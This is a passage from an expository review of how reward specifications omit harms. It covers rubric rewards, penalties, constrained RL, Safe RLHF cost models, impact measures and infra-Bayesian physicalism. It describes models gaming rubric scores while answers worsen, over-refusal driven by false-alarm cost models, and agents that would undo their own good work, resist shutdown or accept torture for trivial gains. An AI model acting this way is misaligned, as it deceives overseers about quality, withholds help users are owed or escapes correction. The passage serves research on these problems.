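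Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had more success with pitfalls drawn from a model's actual mistakes. They collected GPT-5's correct and incorrect solutions to about 16,000 mathematics problems. GPT-5 then compared the two groups and wrote criteria for sound reasoning, errors and unusual insights. During training, a grader linked each criterion to a step of the solution, and an error lowered the reward for that step alone.

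The table compares this method with the approach of Gunjal and colleagues, which gives the whole answer one score. The figures are average accuracies on six mathematics tests. Those in the last column are calculated from the differences that Xie and colleagues report. Training also rewarded all the models for correct final answers.

| Criteria used in training | Reward for each step | One reward for the whole answer |
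|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning only | 71.39% | 68.53% |
| Errors only | 71.97% | 67.69% |
| Insights only | 70.89% | 68.00% |
| All three | 72.53% | 68.96% |

Among the single types, criteria for errors did best when the penalty applied to the faulty step and worst when it applied to the whole answer. The differences within each column are about a point or less, so the order could be chance, but a plausible reason is that penalising a whole solution also discourages its correct steps. In a sample of 1,000 solutions, Xie and colleagues found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong. A single reward for the whole answer would have encouraged those steps too.

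These results are consistent with the medical ones. Mathematics problems have known answers, which makes it easy to separate good solutions from bad ones and look for what went wrong. Examples of bad medical advice are harder to collect because people may not know the advice was bad until a patient has followed it. A list of observed mistakes also leaves out any that nobody has noticed yet.

Writing criteria for faults also takes time and money. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to leave the rubric as it is and change how training uses it.

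### Points that make up for a serious fault

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a different explanation for the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found. It attributes much of the problem to adding up the scores for each criterion, which lets an answer that misses the most important decision make up the lost points with advice that nobody requested.

Its main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When the trained model was told only "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians'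 criteria for that case.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. The table compares an ordinary sum with two alternatives. The first groups the same criteria and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the second, a language model has rewritten each group and added a "failure clause", which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the group fail regardless of what else the answer contains.

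| Edit to the answer | Ordinary sum | Same criteria in groups | Rewritten groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by about 1 point, so the smallest changes in the table may be noise. Under the ordinary sum, recommending a needless and risky test did not lower the reward, because no criterion ruled it out. Grouping the criteria barely changed this. The reward fell substantially only when the grader had failure clauses describing what could go wrong.

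Training produced a similar pattern, though the failure clauses had a smaller effect. Grouping the original criteria raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss without new criteria. Rewritten groups reached 34.5 without failure clauses and 36.8 with them, a gap within the variation between training runs. Making the answers 42% shorter had almost no effect, which suggests that length was not the main cause.

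*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore shows that how criteria are combined matters, but it doesn't rule out that the choice of criteria matters too. Even the rewritten groups with failure clauses left appropriateness well below the untrained model's 54.1. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model brought appropriateness back towards that level, but only by stopping the model from learning. In science, where the criteria are more demanding, grouping them alone helped much less than rewriting them.

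As with other scores that multiply properties together, an answer that has failed a group can't lose any more points in that group, so delaying urgent care by a day loses no more points there than delaying it by an hour.

### When training continues for too long

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimising a partial score can do good at first and harm later. Yang and colleagues found the same sequence when they trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and regularly tested it on a difficult part of HealthBench. A weaker grader provided the rewards, and a stronger one checked the test answers. The stronger grader's score rose to 31.2% by around step 240, then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the weaker grader's score for the same kind of answers kept rising, to 72%.

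The two graders used the same criteria, so omitted harms can't explain the whole gap between them. The cheap grader was also giving credit for things the answers did not contain. Fan and Yoon tested for this by taking answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleting everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. The loss of a good can therefore go undetected even when the rubric explicitly lists that good, if the grader accepts vague reassurance in its place.

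Yang and colleagues' remedy is to randomly leave out some of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on a trick that satisfies the same ones every time. With about half of the criteria left out, the stronger grader's average over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% instead of 28.2%. On science questions, the score still fell from its peak, but by 16.4 points instead of 21.5. Leaving out 60% of the criteria on the medical questions made the results slightly worse than leaving out none.

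On average, this method changes only the scale of the training signal, which GRPO then removes, so any benefit must come from the added randomness. That randomness can make shortcuts less reliable, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. If the full rubric doesn't mention needless high-risk tests, no random selection of its criteria will penalise them.

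## Penalties, separate costs and hard limits

The most direct way to add a missing harm to a score is to measure it, multiply it by a weight λ and subtract the result:

reward − λ × harm.

Suppose an action earns 5 points and causes a harm of 1, while doing nothing earns 0. If harm is given a weight of λ = 3, the action is worth 5 − 3 = 2, so the agent takes it. At λ = 6 it is worth −1, so the agent does nothing. But even at λ = 6, the agent would cause the same harm for 7 points, and at any fixed λ, a large enough reward outweighs the penalty. The harm-penalised utility that Richens and colleagues proposed, U − λh, has the same form.

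A designer can set the weights by asking people which trade-offs they would accept. Shi and Knox invent pairs of outcomes and ask people which outcome in each pair they prefer. Each answer rules out a large share of the remaining combinations of weights, so the number of questions needed grows only in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of reward terms and κ depends on n and on the precision required.

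Shi and Knox rule out negative weights by default, which causes trouble if one of the terms is a harm. Suppose the terms are minutes of conversation and units of pain, and the patient says she would give up a minute of conversation to avoid a unit of pain. Without negative weights, the only way to fit her answer is to set both weights to zero. The designer has to either score freedom from pain instead or search for weights between −1 and 1, as they recommend when a term needs a negative weight.

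### When a finite penalty is enough

A finite penalty can be enough even for harms that should never happen, as Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions*. They study systems that can enter a failure state, such as a crash, and never leave it. A state is viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever. A car too close to a wall to stop in time has not crashed yet, but its state is no longer viable.

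Their Theorem 2 assumes an upper limit on how long failure can take once it has become unavoidable. Under that assumption, there is a finite penalty p* above which every optimal policy avoids failure wherever possible and earns as much as any safe policy could. A designer who doesn't know p* can therefore set the penalty far higher than necessary without changing the best policy.

The penalty may have to be very large. An agent that discounts future rewards also discounts future penalties, so p* can grow exponentially with the time between the point of no return and the failure. In one example, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the safe end, but gains 1 point per unit of time while falling off the other end. If rewards shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7) per unit of time, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed about 4.4 for a fall of 1 unit, 39 for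 3 units and 295 for 5. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest event that makes failure certain.

Purely positive rewards come close to guaranteeing safety in one simple case. Suppose the agent earns 1 at its goal and 0 everywhere else, and can't reach the goal after a crash. An optimal agent will avoid crashing as long as it can reach the goal. But if the goal is out of reach, crashing and staying safe are both worth 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer safety unless crashing carries a penalty, however small.

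More generous positive rewards make the problem worse. A simulated satellite earned 1 point for every step it spent near the right distance from a planet, whatever its speed, so it could earn points on its way to a crash. With a penalty of 1, some states where failure was unavoidable still had higher values than some safe states, and the guarantee required a penalty of 111. The discount factor was 0.6, so a penalty ten steps away counted for about 0.6% of its size.

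This guarantee applies only to harms that the designer wants to rule out completely. In another of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns 1 but leads to failure. The designer allows a small risk of failure, and the agent would reach that limit by taking the risky action 10% of the time. The agent always takes the risky action if the penalty for failure is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency is equally good, so no penalty makes 10% the only best choice.

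A care robot is in a similar position, because every lift carries some risk and a robot that refused to lift anyone would be useless. The proofs also assume that the system's dynamics are deterministic and that the agent finds an optimal policy. Neither assumption holds for a trained robot working among people.

### Side effects nobody listed

Every method so far requires someone to name the harm. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a penalty that would also cover harms nobody had thought of. They give an AI the utility function

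U = u − μR,

where u measures success at a task, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ is the weight on that change.

They require u to have an upper bound that the AI can easily get close to. Suppose making 100 paperclips has an impact of 0.1, and taking over the world's factories to make a trillion has an impact of 1,000. Multiplying by μ = 100 gives penalties of 10 and 100,000. If u is the number of paperclips, the takeover scores far higher, because a trillion is much larger than its penalty. If u is capped at 100, making 100 paperclips scores 90 and the takeover scores −99,900.

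Impact is a difference from some baseline, and Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI never switched on. In one version, designers choose billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For every combination of values w, the AI compares the probability of w if it is on with the probability if it is off, and R is the largest difference:

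R = max over w of |P(w | on) − P(w | off)|.

This version of R can't exceed 1, because it is a difference between two probabilities, although Armstrong and Levinstein write that R has no upper bound. Beyond some point, further damage adds nothing to the penalty, as with a score clipped at a floor. R can also be tiny when the change is enormous. If a million combinations are equally likely without the AI and a million entirely different ones are equally likely with it, R is only one millionth.

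They also suggest measuring how much knowing that the AI was on would change the expected value of the future under many different utility functions. Another option is to measure how much evidence a later observer would need to detect that the AI had ever been on. All of these measure change rather than harm, so curing a disease counts as impact just as spreading one does.

Later researchers tried to measure the loss of options instead. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares how easily the agent could reach each possible state of the world from the baseline and from where things now stand:

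penalty = average over states s of max(0, reach from baseline to s − reach from current state to s).

A penalty for making states unreachable discourages the agent from breaking a vase, because doing so puts every state with an intact vase out of reach. Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, instead penalizes the average absolute change in how well the agent could pursue each of its other goals. It penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring power it doesn't need.

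Both methods can miss an intrinsic harm entirely, because they detect lasting changes and pain can be bad even when it is brief. If the patient's shoulder hurts badly but recovers by noon, the robot can still reach almost every state it could reach before and pursue its other goals equally well.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, look at other people's prospects instead of the agent's own. Their agent has a set of possible value functions V, each describing how well someone could expect to do from a given state. In the version that counts only losses, the agent's reward on finishing its task includes

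α × Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)),

where s₀ is the starting state, s′ is the final state, P(V) is the probability of each value function and α sets how much other people matter. Suppose a nurse's prospects are worth 20 at the start. If the robot leaves her with 15, the minimum is 15, and if it leaves her with 30, the minimum is only 20. The robot loses reward for making her worse off but gains none for making her better off.

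The extra term can reflect the patient's pain, but only if her value function falls when she is in pain. If that function counts only comfort, company and health, her pain is left out again. The agent receives the extra term only when it finishes, so it may also have a reason never to finish if other people's prospects are negative.

### Inaction, offsetting and the baseline

A large weight μ on side effects can make doing nothing the best plan. Suppose a useful plan has a task score of 0.8 and an impact of 0.2, and a harmful plan has a task score of 1 and an impact of 0.24. The useful plan beats doing nothing only if μ is below 4, and it beats the harmful plan only if μ is above 5, so no value of μ makes the agent choose the useful plan. A better measure of impact might separate the two plans more clearly.

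Penalties for side effects can also lead an agent to undo its own good work. Suppose a robot saves a patient's life, and its impact is measured against a world without the robot. Her survival counts as an impact, so the penalty would shrink if she died. Counting only losses removes this incentive, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that their agent might still cause harm and do just enough good to offset it. For example, the robot could break the nurse's favourite mug and tidy her desk, leaving her prospects at 20. If each value function describes a different person, though, a benefit to one person can't offset a loss to another.

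Changing the baseline removes some of these problems and introduces others.

| Baseline | What it can go wrong with |
|---|---|
| The starting state | The patient eats her lunch, which nobody can restore, so the robot gains by stopping her |
| The world in which the agent never acted | The robot saves a life and then gains by undoing the rescue |
| Doing nothing from this moment on | The robot has left a tap running, and the flood now counts as what would have happened anyway |

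The last baseline also depends on what "doing nothing" means, because a robot that does nothing halfway through lifting a patient might hold her still or drop her.

### Limits on expected cost

A constraint replaces the price of harm with a limit. In a constrained Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is no more than d:

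maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d.

Here J_R is the expected total reward and J_C is the expected total of some cost, such as pain. No amount of reward can justify a policy whose expected cost is above d. Below d, the cost doesn't affect how policies are ranked, so an agent that gains reward by causing harm has a reason to cause harm up to that limit.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) shows why a designer might prefer limits to weights. The researchers trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement. When the marker was the only requirement, many of the weights worked. When they added the lava requirement, only 2 of 49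 runs produced a policy that met both requirements and performed well, and with all three requirements, none of 343 runs did.

Instead of fixing a weight in advance, one can let training find it. The agent maximises

J_R − λ(J_C − d),

where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Whenever the cost is above the limit, the algorithm raises λ, and whenever it is below, the algorithm lowers λ, though never past zero. The designer chooses how much harm to allow, and the algorithm searches for the price.

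This can go wrong with the action that earns 5 and causes a harm of 1. Suppose the limit allows the action some of the time and λ starts at 3. The agent always takes the action, so the cost exceeds the limit and λ rises. Once λ passes 5, the agent stops, the cost drops to zero and λ starts to fall. The agent can alternate between always taking the action and never taking it, as in Massiani and colleagues' example with the penalty of 10. Its average cost during training may meet the limit even if the final policy does not.

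Roy and colleagues also explain that if the agent takes a long time to discover how to meet a requirement, λ can grow so large that each training update becomes enormous and learning becomes unstable. They therefore convert the weights into shares that add up to 1. With many requirements, this left too little weight for the main task, so they added success at the task as a further constraint.

They also use only indicator costs, which are 1 at a step where some behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the fraction of steps with that behaviour, so a designer can write "on lava at most 1% of the time" without first finding out what range of costs to expect. To require a behaviour instead of forbidding it, the designer replaces the indicator I with 1 − I. This doesn't turn a penalty into a bonus, so it doesn't change whether the agent gains by ending an episode early.

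An indicator records how often a harm occurs but not how bad it is. If the care robot's cost is 1 for each lift that hurts the patient, a twinge and a fracture count the same. A designer could set separate limits for mild and severe pain, or use the amount of pain as the cost, but would then have to decide how much total pain is acceptable.

Even a strict limit on a measured cost only limits what the designer cares about if the two are closely connected. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) proves that a hard cap on the cost bounds the true objective in a small simulated cleaning task. The proof relies on an identity specific to that task. The task's designers had built in the gap between the proxy and the true objective, whereas nobody knows that gap in advance in a nursing home.

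### Where zero lies

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The predicted scores then serve as the reward. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

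If the scores are 3 and 1, the probability is about 88%. It is the same if they are −3 and −5, because only the difference matters. Adding a different constant to each question's scores wouldn't change any prediction either, since people compare answers to the same question.

Comparing two answers by how harmful they are can show which is less harmful, but it can't by itself set a limit on harm. One cake recipe may be slightly riskier than another because it omits an allergy warning, and one set of bomb instructions may be slightly more dangerous than another. Comparisons within each pair can't show that both recipes are acceptable and both sets of instructions are not. A rule such as "cost at most 0" therefore has no meaning until something else fixes the zero point.

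In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) fixed this problem with extra labels. They asked crowdworkers to compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmfulness, and to mark each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model on the harmfulness comparisons and safety labels.

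To combine the labels with the comparisons, they treated each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of 0. An "unsafe" label means that the answer is more harmful than the imaginary one, which has probability σ(C) if the answer's cost is C. A "safe" label means that it is less harmful, which has probability σ(−C). Training on both kinds of data teaches the cost model to rank answers by harm and to give unsafe answers positive costs and safe answers negative ones.

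Dai and colleagues then maximised the reward subject to a limit on the average cost, using a Lagrange multiplier that changed during training. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small and now very old model. Over three rounds, which included new prompts written to provoke harmful answers, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original.

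They compared one round of this method with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still improved the model less than the changing multiplier, according to GPT-4's judgements.

A limit on the average cost can still allow a dangerous answer. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of 0 or less, but this was too hard to enforce, so they limited the average instead. Safe answers have negative costs, which can offset the positive cost of a dangerous one. If 99 answers cost −1 each and one costs 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of 0. Setting the negative costs to zero before averaging would give 0.5, which exceeds the limit. Although clipping a score at zero usually hides harm, clipping costs this way prevents extra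 safety in one answer from offsetting harm in another.

### Harm models that raise false alarms

A penalty multiplies any error in the measurement of harm. Suppose a useful and harmless answer has a reward of 0.8, a refusal has a reward and a cost of 0, and the cost model mistakenly gives the useful answer a cost of 0.1. Any λ above 8 makes the refusal score higher. Raising λ to prevent more harm therefore also makes the model refuse more harmless requests, unless the cost model becomes more accurate too.

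In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found that Safe RLHF's cost model raised many false alarms. For example, the model gave an unsafe score of 0.70 to an answer that refused to help someone obtain government secrets and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". They concluded that the model was reacting to alarming words instead of the meaning of the answer.

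They also argue that comparisons can outweigh the safety labels, since five answers produce ten pairs but only five labels. In their example, a safe answer is ranked as more harmful than another safe answer, whose cost is −0.9, in ten comparisons and is labeled safe five times. The cost that best fits these data is about 0.1, which is on the unsafe side of zero even though the answer is safe.

That example assumes that training uses each label only once. In Dai and colleagues' formula, every comparison includes the labels of both answers, so an answer's label is counted once for each comparison it appears in. With ten comparisons and ten labels, the best-fitting cost is about −0.45, which is still safe. The false alarms are real, but this argument probably doesn't explain them.

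Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model on 2,500 questions and answers labelled safe or unsafe, without any comparisons. They tested both models on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that contain alarming words. The table shows the test score for each set of answers, where 1 means no mistakes.

| Who judged the answers | Answers from Safe RLHF's model | Answers from the new model |
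|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's cost model | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| The new cost model | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.92 |

On 1,000 other prompts, people confirmed that at least 714 answers from Safe RLHF's language model were safe. Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 86 of those answers as safe. Training with this cost model would have penalised hundreds of harmless answers.

These figures don't show whether labels alone are better than labels with comparisons. When Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier as the cost, their model was much less harmless than with the combined approach. The two groups also used different data, and the new cost model's training set included harmless answers containing sensitive words, which are the problem XSTest measures.

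Pandit and colleagues also replaced the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

J_R − λ × max(0, J_C − d).

They prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute value of the reward. If rewards run from 0 to 5 and the designer tolerates an excess of 0.01, a λ of 500 is enough. The proof assumes that the best safe policy earns at least 0. Without that assumption, if rewards run from −5 to 5, an agent could gain up to 10 by breaking the limit, and the guarantee needs a λ of 1,000. In practice, they chose a moderate λ by experiment.

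People who compared the resulting language model with Safe RLHF's preferred the new one 59.5% of the time for harmlessness and 54.4% for helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win. Both the cost model and the penalty had changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

A developer can also apply a penalty after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) samples several answers from a model and selects the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. It uses a small set of prompts to find the lowest λ that keeps the average cost within a set limit. For Llama-3.2-3B, this λ was 0.6. With no penalty, the selected answers were very harmful. Raising λ to 2.0 made them less helpful and only slightly less harmful.

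That result depended on which judge rated the answers. GPT-4o-mini rated the three settings about the same. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for separate reward and cost models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini was largely rating one overall quality, and they recommend the separate models. Ratings like these can't show whether a penalty reduced harm at the expense of helpfulness. But the separate models came from the Safe RLHF project, and their low correlation doesn't show that they are accurate. If the cost model also reacts to alarming words, it may not be measuring harm.

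Chittepu and colleagues add that a limit on average cost can miss rare but severe failures. One response is to set a separate limit for each training example. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) compares this approach with a single fixed penalty in training Llama2-7b to refuse unsafe requests. The fixed penalty was too strong against refusals of safe requests and too weak on unsafe requests. With separate limits, the model reached a refusal rate of 99.8%, and 96.6% of its answers were harmless. A model that refused everything could also have a very high refusal rate, so performance on ordinary instructions matters too. On those instructions, the trained model's answers won 45.0% of comparisons with the original model's, which suggests a modest loss of usefulness.

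## Decision rules under which no event can count as bad

Penalties and limits work only if an agent acts on the negative terms its designer writes. In one theory of ideal agents, a designer can give agony a utility of −8 and the agent will still choose as if that utility were zero. A better list of harms would not help, because the problem comes from how the agent reasons about things it can't observe.

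Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in November 2021, is a mathematical theory of how an agent might reason about a universe that includes the agent. It combines a cautious decision rule with an unusual view of what has value.

### Choosing by the worst case

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser uses a single probability distribution over what might happen. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a whole set of distributions, K, without treating any of them as more likely than the others. It rates each option by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in K gives it, and picks the option with the highest rating:

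choose the action a that maximises min over P in K of E_P[U | a].

For example, suppose a standard medicine has a utility of 6, and a new one has a utility of 10 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The agent knows only that the new medicine works with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, so the new medicine's expected utility is between 4 and 9. Someone who took the midpoint, 6.5, would choose the new medicine. An infra-Bayesian agent uses the minimum, 4, and chooses the standard one.

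According to *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, infra-Bayesianism addresses problems that arise when an agent's initial hypotheses can't include the true environment. Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) discusses an agent that sees a 0 or a 1 each day. It has a correct hypothesis about the even days but none about the odd days. If it wrongly assumes that the odd days are fair coin flips, it can fail to learn the pattern on the even days too. An infra-Bayesian agent can make no assumption about the odd days and still guarantee itself a minimum expected utility.

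This caution alone does not prevent an agent from treating events as bad. If the agent knows what each option leads to, it can rank a day of agony below a day of dreamless sleep. The problem arises when the agent can never rule out that the agony is already happening somewhere.

### Valuing the programs that the universe runs

Most models of agents, including AIXI, separate the agent from its environment. Kosoy and Appel treat the agent as one of many programs that the physical universe runs. The agent's utility depends only on which programs are running and what they output. A person with a migraine also counts as a program, and an exact simulation of that person would matter just as much.

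The agent decides whether a program is running by considering whether the physical world would look different if the program had a different output. When a pocket calculator works out 7 × 9, its display would be different if the answer were 42, so the agent concludes that the calculation is running.

The test can also give a probability. Suppose a lamp would be on with probability 0.9 if a program's output were 1, and 0.2 if its output were 0. These probabilities differ by 0.7, so the agent concludes that there is at least a 0.7 probability that the program is running. The agent can't set an upper limit below 1, because it might find other effects of the program if it looked more closely at the world.

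The number of copies of a program makes no difference. Kosoy told Filan that she sees no clear way to count them. It is hard to say whether a single computer that calculates everything twice to catch errors is running one copy or two, even if two servers running the same program in different rooms seem to be two copies.

### More programs can never be worse

The monotonicity principle holds that running more programs can never make things worse. If A and B are sets of running programs and the programs' outputs are fixed, then

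if A is contained in B, U(A) ≤ U(B).

The principle follows from the agent's inability to be sure that a program isn't running, not from any aim by Kosoy and Appel to build an optimistic agent. One can describe the world in terms of tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields, and a finer description may reveal programs that a coarser one missed. Kosoy told Filan that something smaller than quantum fields might encode many suffering people without our knowing. The agent can't assign a probability to this, so it assumes the worst. If a program is bad, the worst case is that the universe is already running it, and nothing the agent does can improve on that.

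A designer can still write a utility function that breaks the principle. The agent will then act on a different function, which gives each set of programs the lowest utility of any set that contains it:

U*(A) = min over all B containing A of U(B).

The table applies this to two programs. In one, the nursing-home patient enjoys a song, which adds 5. In the other, she is in agony, which subtracts 8.

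| Programs running | Utility the designer wrote | Utility the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −8 |
| Enjoyment | 5 | −3 |
| Agony | −8 | −8 |
| Both | −3 | −3 |

Enjoyment raises the last column by 5 whether or not she is in agony, and agony doesn't change it. Adding 8 to every number in that column gives 0, 5, 0 and 5, the same scores as counting enjoyment alone. The agent has turned the designer's penalty into a constant, so it chooses as it would if the specification scored only goods.

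### What the principle implies

When worlds are ranked by set inclusion of the programs that matter, no world can be worse than one running none of them, because every set contains the empty set. Creating a suffering being adds a program, so it can never be a net loss under this rule, however much the being suffers. A sum of goods has the same lower limit, but a designer can remove that limit by adding a penalty.

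The agent can still prefer some experiences to others. Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent with no memory that cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. The principle requires that having neither experience is the worst outcome and having both is the best, but it doesn't fix the order of red and green. If the green room is painful, the agent can give it a utility of 1 and the red room 10. It will then choose the red room when it can have only one, but it will choose the painful green room over no experience.

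Death is therefore the worst outcome for a selfish agent. In Kosoy and Appel's version, a life that ends early counts as if it had continued in the worst possible way. Suppose an agent could live for three days, each with a utility between −8 and 5. If it has one day at 5 and then dies, its life has a utility of 5 − 8 − 8 = −11, the same as if it had spent the last two days in agony. It never has reason to prefer death to pain, and Kosoy and Appel note that this makes a selfish agent harder to shut down. AIXI seeks death if all its rewards are negative, but subtracting a constant from each day's utility would not make this agent do so.

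In the same version, if the universe runs the agent's program with several different histories, only the best-off one counts. Ninety-nine copies in pain and one in comfort have the same utility as the comfortable copy alone.

Human preferences don't seem to follow the principle. Respondents in Dolan's valuation of health states judged some states worse than being dead. Kosoy and Appel accept that such preferences seem coherent. In 2021 they found it most plausible that an ideal physicalist must obey the principle but humans are not ideal physicalists. They also considered that the theory might be wrong, that people should accept its odd consequences, or that an agent can never be certain that death is the end. An agent that gives some probability to an afterlife can rank death above the very worst outcome. A year later, Kosoy still regarded the conflict with human preferences as the strongest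 objection to the theory.

### Torture for an ice cream

The problem may extend beyond physicalism. In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle, and I think this is a problem* (LessWrong, April 2023), David Matolcsi derives the principle from infra-Bayesianism and the assumption that torturing two identical people in exactly the same way is less than twice as bad as torturing one. The total badness might, for example, grow with the square root or the logarithm of the number of copies.

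In his example, an agent can create a new person and torture him for a hundred years, and in return a child gets an ice cream. The agent knows nothing about some parts of the universe, such as the inside of quarks, so it assumes that they contain enormous numbers of every possible bad event. These include exact copies of the torture it is considering, so one more adds very little. It does not assume that the quarks contain any ice creams, because that would be good, so the child's ice cream keeps its full value.

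To put numbers on this, suppose that the ice cream has a utility of 1 and that n identical tortures have a utility of −1,000,000 × √n. If there are no others, the torture costs a million. If the agent assumes that a trillion copies already exist, one more costs

1,000,000 × (√(10¹² + 1) − √10¹²) ≈ 0.5,

so the agent accepts the offer. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, identical copies add nothing, so a single hidden copy is enough to reduce the cost to zero.

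An ordinary expected-utility maximiser might also suspect that a vast universe contains many copies of the torture. Matolcsi points out that such an agent would have no reason to expect more hidden tortures than hidden ice creams. If extra copies of each count for less at the same rate, the torture is still a million times as important as the ice cream, so the agent refuses.

One remedy is to count every copy in full. The extra torture then counts as a loss of a million however many others exist, so the agent refuses, provided there is some limit on how many hidden copies it has to imagine. Matolcsi accepts that this would work for infra-Bayesianism in general, but physicalism would need substantial changes because it relies on not adding copies together.

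Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. If the agent had learned that at most 100 copies of the torture could exist, one more would count as a loss of at least 1,000,000 × (√101 − √100), or about 50,000, and it would refuse the ice cream. So worst-case reasoning doesn't always make an agent ignore harm. But her own theory allows anything to be simulated, because this gives its hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. She conjectures that these properties matter for learning, but doesn't know whether they are necessary.

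A reader of the critique proposed changing the worst-case rule to give a wasteland a utility of zero and assume that uncertainty moves every outcome towards zero instead of downwards. Random damage usually makes things worse, because most places that people care about are in better condition than a wasteland. But a minefield is worse than a wasteland, and meteorites landing on it would improve it by setting off some of the mines. Nobody in the discussion worked out whether the rest of the mathematics would still hold after this change.

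### Whether the agent would cause much suffering

Kosoy and Appel thought the practical damage might be small, because any resources an agent uses to create suffering could have created something good instead. If a computer can run only ten programs and each happy life adds 5 utility, an agent that assigns suffering zero will still fill the computer with happy lives. Kosoy added that the universe is effectively finite, so valuing some programs positively makes others bad in practice because they take up room.

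They identify two kinds of situation in which the agent could go wrong. It might have to choose between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, though they think something must already have gone badly wrong by then. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some terrible. They see little incentive for this in general, but an agent that has to satisfy several people at once could build each person a private world, and Alice's might contain atrocities against a simulated Bob.

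Matolcsi strongly opposes this reasoning. In a discussion under his critique, a reader imagined an agent that values copies less and less. It would fill the universe with the best possible lives, then with progressively worse ones to avoid repeating itself. Matolcsi thinks that a large enough negative utility for suffering would probably prevent the agent from creating very bad lives, but an infra-Bayesian agent that can't treat any event as bad would have no reason to avoid creating miserable lives once it had used up the good ones.

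The argument about wasted resources also holds only if suffering competes with good things. In the ice cream example, the torture is how the child gets the ice cream, so avoiding the torture would mean giving up the ice cream. The care robot's fast lift similarly saves time for conversation. An agent that follows the monotonicity principle would avoid pointless cruelty because it is wasteful, but would accept any amount of suffering that produced even a small benefit.

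Kosoy answered that she wasn't proposing to build a powerful AI on these assumptions now. She sees them as directions for research, and that research might eventually justify enough confidence to do so.

### Removing the requirement

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) presents a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle, using mathematics developed by Kosoy. This version changes the bridge transform, which turns the agent's beliefs about physics and programs into beliefs about which programs are running.

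The original bridge transform, which Ogren calls the liberal version, keeps every possibility consistent with those beliefs, always including the possibility that every program is running. The new, conservative version starts with only the possibilities in which no more programs are running than the beliefs require, then adds some others to keep the result consistent. An agent that uses the conservative version can conclude that a program isn't running, so it can also prefer that the program not run.

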